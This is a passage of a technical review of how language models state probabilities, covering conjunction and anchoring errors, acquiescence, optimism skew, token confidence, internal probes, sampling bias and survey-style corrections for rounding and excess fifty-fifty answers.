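GPT-5 makes conjunction errors in the same direction as people, but about a third as often. Its errors are also milder, because it almost never rated the conjunction as more likely than both of its parts, whereas people did so in 37 percent of their errors. GPT-5 gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won, so it was not merely recalling the result.

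The participants' answers are too inconsistent for the simple noise model to explain. If they had misread half of their memories, every answer would average 50 and the four combinations would total 200, which is 100 points too many. Their actual total was off by 125 points.

GPT-5's totals were nearly perfect partly because of the procedure. Imannezhad and colleagues let the model see its last seven questions and answers, and the questions about single states came first, in a block of six. After giving Trump 62 percent in Ohio, it could give Biden 38 by subtraction. People also answered these questions in one block and did much worse, so seeing earlier answers doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5 did better. But it may explain why the totals from GPT-5.1, which answered each question separately, were much further from 100 percent. It may also explain GPT-5's remaining conjunction errors, because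 most "and" questions came after the model could no longer see its single-state answers.

Across the 553 runs, GPT-5's errors on "and" and on "or" had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people. Imannezhad and colleagues infer that a single mechanism produces both. Arithmetic offers a simpler explanation. If answers obey the addition rule that Costello and Watts tested, then

$$P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A)=P(B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

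If an "and" answer is too high, the matching "or" answer is then too low by the same amount. We would expect the correlation and the almost identical error rates if GPT-5's answers nearly fit this rule.

Other models rarely make conjunction errors on plain questions. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found them in 0 to 10 percent of cases for five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. When evidence accumulated in one direction, the same models' probabilities should have risen or fallen steadily, but they moved the wrong way in 27 to 47 percent of cases.

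### Joint questions, anchors and weighted estimates

Alongside the tests of response scales, Jhang asked several models questions modelled on the Linda problem. Each of 20 new character sketches came with four statements: one that fitted the character, one that was unlikely, one that combined the two with "and", and one that combined them with "or". Jhang either asked about each statement in a separate conversation or asked for all four probabilities in one reply.

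Asking about the two statements separately raised the conjunction's probability relative to that of its unlikely part by 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 3.4 and 3.3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort. The difference runs in the same direction as in people, who make the error less often when the relation between the statements is obvious. Even when Jhang asked separately, Claude Sonnet and one version of Gemini gave the conjunction a lower average probability than its unlikely part, so the increase does not mean that the models broke the rule.

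Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Jhang asked for factual quantities after showing the model a number that supposedly came from a random generator. It was either one and a half times the true value or the true value divided by one and a half. The anchoring index is

$$\frac{\ln(\text{answer after high number})-\ln(\text{answer after low number})}{\ln(\text{high number})-\ln(\text{low number})}$$

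An index of 0 means the number shown to the model had no effect, and 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the numbers did. For example, if the true value is 100, the model is shown either 150 or about 67. If it answers 110 and 100 respectively, the index is 0.12. The small model Qwen3-8B had an average index of 0.95, so it mostly repeated the human error in an extreme form. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indexes.

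Jhang also tested a proposed remedy, which is to ask the model for five estimates with weights and take the weighted average. This cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. In another test, Jhang told a model that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, a question whose obvious answer is 100 percent. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers about 11 points further from 100 percent but moved Claude Sonnet's about 4 points closer.

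A later experiment separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. Four models solved Bayesian problems and calculated the overall success rate of two groups combined. One version of the group problems gave success rates, and another gave the equivalent failure rates. For example, if 60 percent of people are in a group with a 50 percent success rate and the rest are in one with a 40 percent success rate, the overall success rate is 46 percent under either wording.

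| Average (points) | One direct answer | Answer after written arithmetic | Five estimates, no weights | Five weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on Bayesian problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error on group problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between success and failure wording | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Adding the request for weights increased the three measures by 2.8, 2.1 and 3.9 points. When Jhang averaged the five estimates from the weighted replies equally instead, the results changed by less than 0.1 points, so the weights themselves did not cause the increase. The request must have led the models to produce worse estimates.

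Asking for five weighted estimates instead of a single direct answer gave worse results on the Bayesian problems and better results on the group problems, so it is not a general remedy for bias. When the answer could be calculated, asking the model to write out the arithmetic worked far better.

### Hindsight and yes-or-no questions

Some effects in models are the opposite of those in people. People who learn how something turned out tend to overstate how likely it had seemed beforehand. Jhang tested this hindsight effect with situations from ProbCOPA by telling models the outcome, then asking them to set it aside and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a slightly *lower* probability than they had without knowing it.

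The instruction to ignore the outcome may have caused part of this overcorrection. When Jhang removed that instruction, answers rose by 3.9 points for Claude Sonnet and 0.9 points for Gemini at the higher level of effort. Labelling one option as the default or status quo sways people, but it had no confirmed effect on any model.

People tend to agree with whatever statement a yes-or-no survey question contains, and one estimate puts this acquiescence effect at about 10 percent. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for it and other human response biases in language models in 2024 and found no consistent pattern. Their test of acquiescence used only 176 questions and models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation. It also used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", to which a "yes" or "no" can be ambiguous.

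Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five newer models on a much larger set of questions about legal texts. A neutral question might ask whether a contract clause is valid or void. Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" If models were acquiescent, the versions with "is" and "agree" should have produced more answers that meant "valid". In English, they produced fewer for all five models. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

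Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no" whatever it means. The English counts don't support the claim that its meaning makes no difference. The table shows how often each model rejected the statement, for example by giving an answer that meant the clause is void. Under the "disagree" wording, a model does this by answering "yes".

| Answers rejecting the statement (%) | Neutral | "Is this…?" | "Do you agree…?" | "Do you disagree…?" |
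|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 41 | 33 | 59 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20 | 62 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12 | 29 | 25 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48 | 63 | 62 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 63 | 58 | 57 |

All five models rejected the statement more often under the "disagree" wording than under the neutral wording, whereas a simple tendency to answer "no" should have reduced rejections. Braun counts this as a lean toward "no" because he compares the number of "no" answers with the neutral answers that had the opposite meaning. It is more accurate to say that the models became more likely to reject a statement when the question presented only that statement. In the "is" and "agree" versions, this is still the reverse of acquiescence, but it may not be a bias, because the neutral question always listed the same option first and the models may have chosen that option more often for that reason.

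Models also differ in whether they lean toward "yes" or "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". One question was whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Most models leaned toward one answer whatever the logic required, some toward "yes" and others toward "no".

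Hasan and colleagues measured accuracy separately on questions where "yes" was correct and on those where "no" was, and kept the lower figure so that a model could not score well by favouring one answer. Only nine models did better than chance. Accuracy also differed by up to 64 percentage points depending on whether a question expressed negation with a word such as "incorrect" or with "not correct". Researchers should therefore avoid inferring a probability from answers to a single yes-or-no wording.

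### Optimism, or overrating whatever the question names

People tend to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Cho and Koshiyama looked for this optimism in 16 models, using 60 everyday scenarios such as an exam or a business project. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability of success and the probability of failure. Their measure, called Skew, is

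$$\text{Skew}=P(\text{success})-\big(100-P(\text{failure})\big)$$

The paper calls a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive, as it was for 14 of the 16. Average Skew ranged from 16.6 points for GLM-4.7-flash to −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 10.0, Gemini Pro 3.1 at 4.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1. When a scenario stated the probability outright, every model repeated it correctly and Skew was zero.

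It is doubtful that this is optimism, because Skew is the sum of the two answers minus 100. A model that gives every project a 95 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of failure is very optimistic but has a Skew of zero. A model that adds five points to the probability of whatever event the question names, good or bad, has a Skew of 10. Answers of 70 percent for success and 15 percent for failure count as pessimistic, although they favour success.

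On these questions, most models' answers for an event and its negation add up to more than 100 percent. Random error of the kind in Costello and Watts's model can't explain this, because the two errors cancel on average. People's estimates for such pairs also tend to add up to about 100 percent on average, so the models' excess looks more like the human pattern for events divided into several parts than the human pattern for opposites.

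Later training can change the size and direction of the excess. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 chat models with the base models they were built from. In all five Qwen pairs, Skew was 6 to 16 points lower in the chat version. In all four Llama pairs, it was 15 to 41 points higher, although two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60 percent of the time.

Cho and Koshiyama treat answers of exactly 50 as refusals and leave them out of Skew. They also report how common these answers were, which studies rarely do. The share ranged from 2 to 30 percent of replies, depending on the model. Some of these 50s may have been real estimates, since the scenarios were meant to have reasonable probabilities between 20 and 80 percent. Still, the wide range suggests that models differ greatly in how readily they answer 50.

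Researchers could distinguish optimism from a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question names by adding pairs of questions about neutral outcomes, such as whether the next bus will have an even or an odd number. A model with that tendency should give probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent on these pairs too. Researchers would need recorded outcomes to tell whether a model's probabilities of success are too high in the original scenarios.

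## What token probabilities and internal signals add

When a survey respondent answers 90, the researcher can ask a follow-up question but can't find out how close the person came to answering 85. With a language model, a researcher can partly find this out by reading the probability of each token the model might have written, or by asking the same question hundreds of times. A researcher can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) to predict, for example, whether an answer is right. Each of these methods might reveal a more precise belief behind a round number.

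### One answer, three token confidences

Studies differ on whether stated confidence or token confidence is better calibrated. One reason is that an answer's token confidence depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang measured the size of this effect in five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 combinations.

Each model gave a short answer and a probability that the answer was right. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed. They computed the token confidence of that answer after three texts: the question alone, the question with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, and the original prompt with "Guess:" at the start of the reply. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

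| | Stated confidence | Token, bare question | Token, "Answer:" | Token, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.549 | 0.757 |
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.297 | 0.308 |
| Average token confidence | – | 0.149 | 0.185 | 0.732 |

The average expected calibration error (ECE) of the token scores is nearly the same after the bare question as after the original prompt, but only because ECE treats underconfidence and overconfidence the same. Token confidence was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. Within each combination, the gap in ECE between stated and token confidence changed by 0.287 on average, nearly the size of the gap after the bare question (0.304). In 8 of the 20, the change reversed which score had the lower ECE.

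Most of the change came from the instruction. When Kim and Kang asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, the token AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.722. This is probably because a chat model normally answers a bare question with a sentence, such as "The capital of Peru is Lima." "Lima" is then an unlikely first word, even if the model gives it a much higher probability than any other city. In a multiple-choice version, where every prompt asked for a single letter, the ECE gap shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, which fits this explanation.

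Token confidence therefore can't serve as a neutral standard for judging stated confidence, because it depends on which prompt the researcher measures it under. The natural choice is the prompt that produced the answer, and token confidence measured that way ranked answers better than stated confidence did. But this choice also raises the score of whatever the model wrote under that prompt. Under the original prompt, the answer a model had given there scored 0.187 higher than the answer it had given to the same question under another prompt. After the bare question, the two answers scored almost the same.

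Wording affects stated confidence too. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, models' stated confidence in a correct answer was 0.114 higher if it used the dataset's main name for something rather than an accepted alternative. Their confidence was only 0.056 higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones.

### The numbers a model could have written

Token probabilities can also show which other ratings a model might have given. If a model writes 95 and its next most likely choices are 94 and 96, the rating may reflect a precise estimate. Dai and Wang looked at the five most likely tokens when two models wrote their ratings on MMLU. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of 5 held 92.4 percent of the probability for LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1 percent for Qwen3-235B, so the main alternatives to 95 are other round numbers, such as 90 and 100, rather than 94 or 96. On the 0–20 scale, the shares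 were 67.3 and 69.8 percent.

These totals don't show how the probability spreads over the round numbers. A model that puts 99 percent on 95 and one that splits its probability equally between 90 and 95 would look the same, although only the second has information that the written number leaves out. The figure for Qwen3 is also hard to interpret, because Qwen3 models write 95 as two tokens, "9" and "5", and Dai and Wang don't explain how they combined the two tokens' probabilities.

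Less round numbers do get some probability. At temperature 1, where a model samples its rating directly from the token probabilities, 81.4 percent of LLaMA-4-Maverick's ratings were multiples of 5. For this to be consistent with the 92.4 percent figure, numbers outside the top five must have at least about 12 percent of the probability.

A researcher can use this information by taking the weighted mean of all the permitted numbers, as with the digits after "0.", instead of the most likely number alone. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, rescales the probabilities of the permitted numbers so that they add to 1. In the invented example below, the model would write 95 for both answers at temperature zero, but the weighted means are 9 points apart.

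| | P(60) | P(90) | P(95) | P(100) | Most likely number | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 95 | 94.25 |
| Second answer | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0 | 95 | 85.25 |

*TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same argument about models that grade other models' texts: very different distributions can have the same most likely score.

The calculation is harder when a model writes each digit separately. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, add the expected values of the tens digit *t* and the units digit *u*:

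$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(t=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(u=d)$$

This is an approximation, because the units digit depends on the tens digit, and the researcher sees the units probabilities only for the tens digit that the model wrote. Suppose a model would write 95 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4, so the true mean is 89. If the model writes "9", the units digit after it is always 5, and the formula gives 86 + 5 = 91. The formula also gives the wrong answer when 100 is a possible response, because it treats the leading 1 as a tens digit. With probabilities of 0.7 on 95 and 0.3 on 100, the mean is 96.5, but the formula gives 71.

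### More values, little more information

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Besides AUROC and ECE, they report AUARC, the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a system withholds more and more of its least confident ones.

| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
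| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Weighted mean | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Average of four stated numbers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Token confidence in the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |

The model stated only 8 to 12 different numbers per task, while the weighted means took between 630 and 2,227 different values. The finer scale helps when a developer needs a threshold for withholding answers. On one set of film reviews, reaching 98 percent accuracy required withholding 39.7 percent of the answers when the threshold was applied to stated numbers and 28.1 percent when it was applied to weighted means.

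However, the finer values added little information about which answers were right. In the form used here, AUARC penalises ties, so even breaking them at random would raise it. AUROC gives a tie half credit, the same as a random order would get on average, and it rose by only 0.009. If 30 percent of the pairs of right and wrong answers had been tied and the other pairs had kept their order, the weighted mean would have put the right answer first in about 53 percent of the tied pairs, compared with 50 percent for a random order.

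The weighted mean also left the calibration error almost unchanged. When nearly all the token probability is on high numbers, the weighted mean is high too. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found this pattern in a model that rated its certainty on a scale where 5 meant certain. In situations that called for uncertainty, the model expressed certainty 80 percent of the time, and most of the token probability was on "5".

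The results are somewhat better for models that grade texts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean score consistently beat the most likely score, and *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that it usually did. But when a model reasons in writing before it gives a score, it tends to put most of its probability on one number. The mean and the most likely score are then nearly the same, which limits the method's use with current reasoning models. Several commercial services also don't return token probabilities.

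### Probing a forecaster

Probes use a model's internal signals instead of the probability it writes. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. The questions were open-ended, such as which court would hold a particular hearing. The model usually read up to five news articles, reasoned in writing, and then gave a short answer and the probability that it was right.

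The researchers trained probes on questions with known outcomes to predict whether the model's answer was right. They repeated the experiment with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | Stated AUROC | Probe AUROC | Stated ECE | Probe ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
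| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the specialised forecaster, the probe halved the calibration error but ranked answers no better than the stated probabilities did. Answers with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70 percent of the time, and those with about 0.75 were right 44 percent. A researcher could correct this overconfidence without looking inside the model, by mapping 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44. The probe was trained on thousands of outcomes, so its lower calibration error doesn't show that the forecaster had information missing from its stated probabilities.

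Comparing a probe with stated probabilities is fairer when both are fitted to outcomes. Sarfati and colleagues did this on competition mathematics, using a Qwen3-8B model trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better than any other score, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the next best.

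For the two GLM models, the probes also ranked forecasts better, which simple rescaling of the stated numbers could not achieve. Some of that advantage may come from the written reasoning, which sometimes already contained a draft answer (for GLM-4.7-Flash) or a stated probability (for GLM-4.5-Air). After the researchers excluded those replies, the AUROC gain was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with a 95 percent interval that just included zero, and 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) likewise found that probes beat stated confidence on both ranking and calibration in two other models, including on datasets the probes were not trained on. So some models' internal signals contain information about their errors that is missing from their stated numbers.

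That information may be more about the question than the answer. Probes on the Eternis model reached an AUROC of about 0.76 even at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. When the researchers made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer to 67 percent of the questions, and its stated confidence was closely correlated with its usual confidence (rank correlation 0.90).

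A classifier can predict a model's mistakes quite well by learning which kinds of question are hard. It could learn, for example, that questions about obscure films often produce errors, without measuring the model's belief in any particular answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five small Qwen2.5 models to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, most probes became informative in the first layer or two, but in 9 of 11 cases a probe at that depth did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question. Probes in deeper layers did better than that classifier.

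A probe for correctness may not measure the signal behind the model's stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained separate probes for accuracy and stated confidence in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both worked, but they relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, so moving the activations along one direction hardly changes the other probe's reading.

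### Sampling at a given probability

If a model gave each answer in proportion to its confidence in that answer, counting its answers over many runs would measure its beliefs directly. Keeling and Street warn that no known mechanism guarantees this. Researchers can test whether it holds in cases where the right frequency is known.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, in 1,024 separate conversations. An attacker who knows how often a model inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least. If the model inspects all four equally often, the attack succeeds 75 percent of the time. Against the models' actual choices, it would have succeeded 96.6 to 99.9 percent of the time, because each model chose one server only 0.1 to 3.4 percent of the time. The models' written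 reasoning showed that they understood the target distributions.

Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. When asked for a random digit, Qwen3-8B put 97 percent of its token probability on two digits. Its base version, before the later stages of training, gave each digit between 5 and 14 percent, so those stages probably made the imbalance much worse. A model that was shown all its earlier draws came close to using each digit equally often, partly by avoiding recent digits, which it can't do when a researcher asks the same question in separate conversations.

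Models show the same bias when they complete a story. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) describes a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and someone takes one without looking. The chance of red is 99/197, or 50.3 percent, but GPT-4o put 99.7 percent of its token probability on "red". GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the colour mentioned first, and GPT-5.2 always favoured the colour with more marbles. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model answered "heads" to every coin toss and "4" to every roll of a die.

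Such a model can still give the correct odds when asked. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes this gap between stating a probability and sampling from it as a recurring pattern. A token probability of 99.7 percent for "red" is therefore a prediction about the next word, and a poor guide to the probability the model would give for red if asked.

Simulated survey respondents show a similar gap. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models matched the distribution of human answers better when they wrote the whole distribution in one reply than when researchers sampled individual answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared the average probabilities that models gave to each response option with people's answers. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the distance was between 0.04 and 0.16. When each simulated respondent's probabilities became a single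 rounded answer, the distance rose to between 0.22 and 0.41.

Sampling is more useful for predicting whether an answer is right. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared agreement among ten sampled answers, a probe's score, and stated confidence. They asked for confidence in words, such as "fairly confident", and converted the words to numbers.

| Score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
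| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence. The Brier score is approximately

$$\bar y(1-\bar y)+\text{calibration term}-\text{resolution}$$

where *ȳ* is the share of right answers. Here it was 28 percent, so the first part is 0.202 for all three scores. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error because it mostly stayed near that average. Agreement had twice the resolution, which more than made up for its worse calibration. A simple reason why agreement works is that a model without the relevant knowledge often guesses differently each time. If 7 of 10 replies agree, that is useful evidence about accuracy, but it doesn't follow that the model believes the answer with 70 percent confidence.

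### Looking for one belief behind the readings

If a stated number reports a belief, other ways of asking about the same belief should give similar results. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, ratings from 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the verbal labels and −0.07 with decisions about whether to answer at all. For those decisions, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and passing scored zero. The expected score from answering, *p* − 2(1 − *p*), is positive when the probability *p* of being right is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27 percent of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

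Larger models do show a link between confidence and decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They measured token confidence and stated confidence, then asked the questions again with the option not to answer. Each measure helped predict when the models would abstain, even after accounting for the other, although stated confidence was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that activations just after the answer explain 38 percent of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explain.

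Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's activations directly. Pushing them in a "high-confidence" direction made the model abstain less, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the researchers found the direction by contrasting cases where the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with cases where the margin was small. Such a direction could change how often the model abstains even if it represented only a readiness to answer, not a belief about being right.

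Token probabilities can show which other numbers a model might have written, but not whether any of them reflects a belief. Sampling shows how stable an answer is, and a probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, though the model may not use it. The best evidence of a real degree of belief would be a signal that predicts correctness and changes the model's decisions when researchers alter that signal.

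Researchers could test whether a round number hides a finer belief of this kind by looking only at answers that a model rated exactly 90. If the weighted mean or a probe ranked the right answers above the wrong ones, the model would have information that its rating of 90 didn't convey. If the same ranking also predicted which of those questions the model would decline to answer, the model would probably be using that information.

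## How to correct scores for rounding, focal answers and shrinkage

Whether to correct a model's probabilities depends on what the score is meant to measure. To measure how good the model is as a forecasting tool, a researcher should score the probabilities it gives users, without correction. If the model's underlying probability is 88 percent but it states 69, users will act on 69. Corrections are needed only to estimate the underlying probability from the stated one, which is the purpose survey researchers developed them for.

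Recalibration replaces each stated probability with a corrected one, but it usually doesn't reveal what the model believes. Suppose a model is right 85 percent of the time when it gives a probability of 95 percent, so a developer publishes 85 instead. That replacement can work very well even if the model never believed anything close to 85 percent. The developer has built a new forecaster and should score its output as given.

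### From answers to intervals

The best-developed method of allowing for rounding first estimates how a person rounds, then turns each answer into a range. Giustinelli and colleagues built it on an earlier method by Manski and Molinari.

1. Sort the person's answers by subject (health, personal finances or the general economy) and by part of the scale (tails or centre).
2. In each group, find the finest rounding unit that at least two answers support. If only one answer in the group supports it, the other may come from a different subject.
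3. Replace each answer with an interval one unit wide, centred on the answer and cut off at 0 and 100.

For example, if a person answers 5, 30, 60 and 85, the rounding units are 5 in the tails and 10 in the centre. The intervals are then 2.5–7.5, 25–35, 55–65 and 82.5–87.5. If the same person also answers 2, but gives no other answer that fine, the unit in the tails stays at 5 and the 2 becomes the interval 0–4.5. If the person answers both 2 and 98, the method treats all their answers in the tails as exact. A refusal to answer becomes the interval 0–100.

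The method requires two answers because assigning too fine a rounding unit is worse than assigning one that is too coarse. With too fine a unit, the belief may lie outside the interval, and any conclusion drawn from the interval may be false. Too coarse a unit only makes the interval wider than necessary, so it still contains the belief.

Here are the widths of the intervals for three questions in the 2014 Health and Retirement Study.

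| Width of interval (points) | Living to 75 (%) | Working full-time past 62 (%) | Mutual funds rising (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (taken as exact) | 7.2 | 21.0 | 6.0 |
| Up to 5 | 31.6 | 40.9 | 25.9 |
| More than 5, up to 10 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 49.7 |
| More than 10, below 100 | 14.3 | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| 100 (no information) | 3.0 | 0.6 | 9.7 |

Giustinelli and colleagues assume that each person has one exact belief somewhere in the interval, but they don't assume where. The method also works for someone whose belief is a range, as long as the interval covers the whole range. The interval may often be too narrow for that. Among people who had only a range in mind when interviewers asked about dementia, the median range was 20 points wide, and most of the intervals in the table are no wider than 10 points.

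### Bounds on the Brier score

An interval for the model's belief gives bounds on the belief's Brier score. If the belief lies between *l* and *u*, its squared error is between (1 − *u*)² and (1 − *l*)² when the event happens, and between *l*² and *u*² when it doesn't. For example, a model that rounds to the nearest 0.10 and answers 0.90 has a belief between 0.85 and 0.95. If the event happens, the squared error of that belief is between 0.0025 and 0.0225, while the squared error of the stated answer is 0.01.

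The table applies this to six invented answers. All are multiples of 10, with at least two in the tails and at least two in the centre, so the rounding unit is 10 throughout.

| Answer | Event happened? | Lowest error | Error as stated | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0225 |
| 0.20 | No | 0.0225 | 0.0400 | 0.0625 |
| 0.40 | Yes | 0.3025 | 0.3600 | 0.4225 |
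| 0.60 | No | 0.3025 | 0.3600 | 0.4225 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 0.0625 | 0.0900 | 0.1225 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0225 |
| Average | | 0.116 | 0.145 | 0.179 |

When no interval reaches 0 or 1, a formula gives the same bounds. With *h* for half the rounding unit and MAE for the average distance between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, the bounds are

$$\mathrm{BS}+h^2\pm2h\cdot\mathrm{MAE}$$

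Here that is 0.145 + 0.0025 ± 0.0317. Adding questions doesn't narrow the bounds, because the lowest score requires every belief to lie at the end of its interval nearer the outcome, and the highest requires every belief to lie at the farther end. Neither case is plausible. If beliefs are spread evenly within the intervals, their expected score differs from the score of the answers by at most the average loss from rounding, about 0.0008 for a unit of 10 points. The beliefs score better by that amount if the detail lost in rounding was fully informative, and worse if it was only noise.

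So for a model that rounds to fives or tens, the bounds are far too wide to rank it against others, and the stated numbers already give nearly the right score. Intervals are more useful for very coarse answers. When a respondent uses only 0, 50 and 100, the squared error of the belief behind a 50 could be anywhere from 0.0625 to 0.5625, but the answer always scores 0.25.

### What goes wrong when the respondent is a model

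The two-answer rule suits people, who gave an average of 107 answers each over seven waves, but a model can give thousands. Dai and Wang put 3,136 questions to each of their main models, and at least 3.5 percent of every model's ratings on the 0–100 scale, or roughly 110 ratings, were not multiples of 5. Just two such ratings in the tails are enough for the method to treat all of a model's tail answers as exact. A researcher would have to use a share instead of a count, for example by ignoring any rounding unit supported by fewer than one in ten answers.

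A person's rounding habit also lasts for years, while a model's depends on the scale. GPT-5.2 favoured multiples of 5 on both the 0–100 and the 0–20 scale, even though 5 points on the 0–20 scale equal 25 percentage points. The researcher therefore has to estimate the rounding unit separately for each scale and calculate the interval on that scale before converting it to percentages. On a scale from 3 to 38, an answer of 35 with a unit of 5 means 32.5 to 37.5, or 84 to 99 percent.

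The method assumes that a respondent rounds to the nearest round number, but a model might write a stock answer such as 95 whatever its belief. Asking each question on two scales would test this. Suppose a model answers 95 on a 0–100 scale with a rounding unit of 5, which gives an interval of 92.5 to 97.5 percent. If it then answers 15 on a 0–20 scale with the same unit, the interval is 62.5 to 87.5 percent. The intervals don't overlap, so rounding a single belief to the nearest step could not have produced both answers. If this happened often, the researcher should drop the intervals rather than widen them until they overlap.

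Forecasting systems also tend to average several replies. The average of 60, 70 and 70 is 66.7, which looks precise although every reply was rounded. A researcher should estimate the rounding unit from the individual replies.

### Redistributing the extra 50s

Rounding intervals don't help when a person says "fifty-fifty" because they have no idea. In 2002, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues proposed two procedures for correcting such answers in surveys that had already asked open-ended questions. Both estimate how many answers would have been 50 with a visible numerical scale, treat the remaining 50s as excess, and spread the excess over other values.

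Suppose 30 of 100 people answer 50 percent to an open-ended question, and the other 70 give answers that average 20 percent. The overall average is 29 percent. In a similar group that sees a numerical scale, only 12 percent of people answer 50. The researcher therefore treats 18 of the 30 answers as excess. The simplest way to redistribute them is in proportion to the other answers, so a value chosen by 14 people counts as if 17.6 people had chosen it. The average falls to 23.6 percent.

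This correction depends on strong assumptions. The share of 50s on the visible scale has to hold for the question and the kind of people being studied, but it varies with the subject and with numeracy. Proportional redistribution also assumes that people who said "fifty-fifty" would otherwise have answered like everyone else. That is doubtful if they know less, because their answers might be less accurate or they might have no probability in mind. The correction also does not change other uninformative answers, such as a thoughtless 80.

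Even if the assumptions hold, the method corrects the distribution of answers for a group, not any one person's answer. It doesn't identify which 18 people gave the excess 50s or what each of them believed. It can improve an estimate of the average belief, but it can't supply the individual probabilities needed for a Brier score. If we replaced a model's 50s with new values, we would be scoring forecasts the model didn't make.

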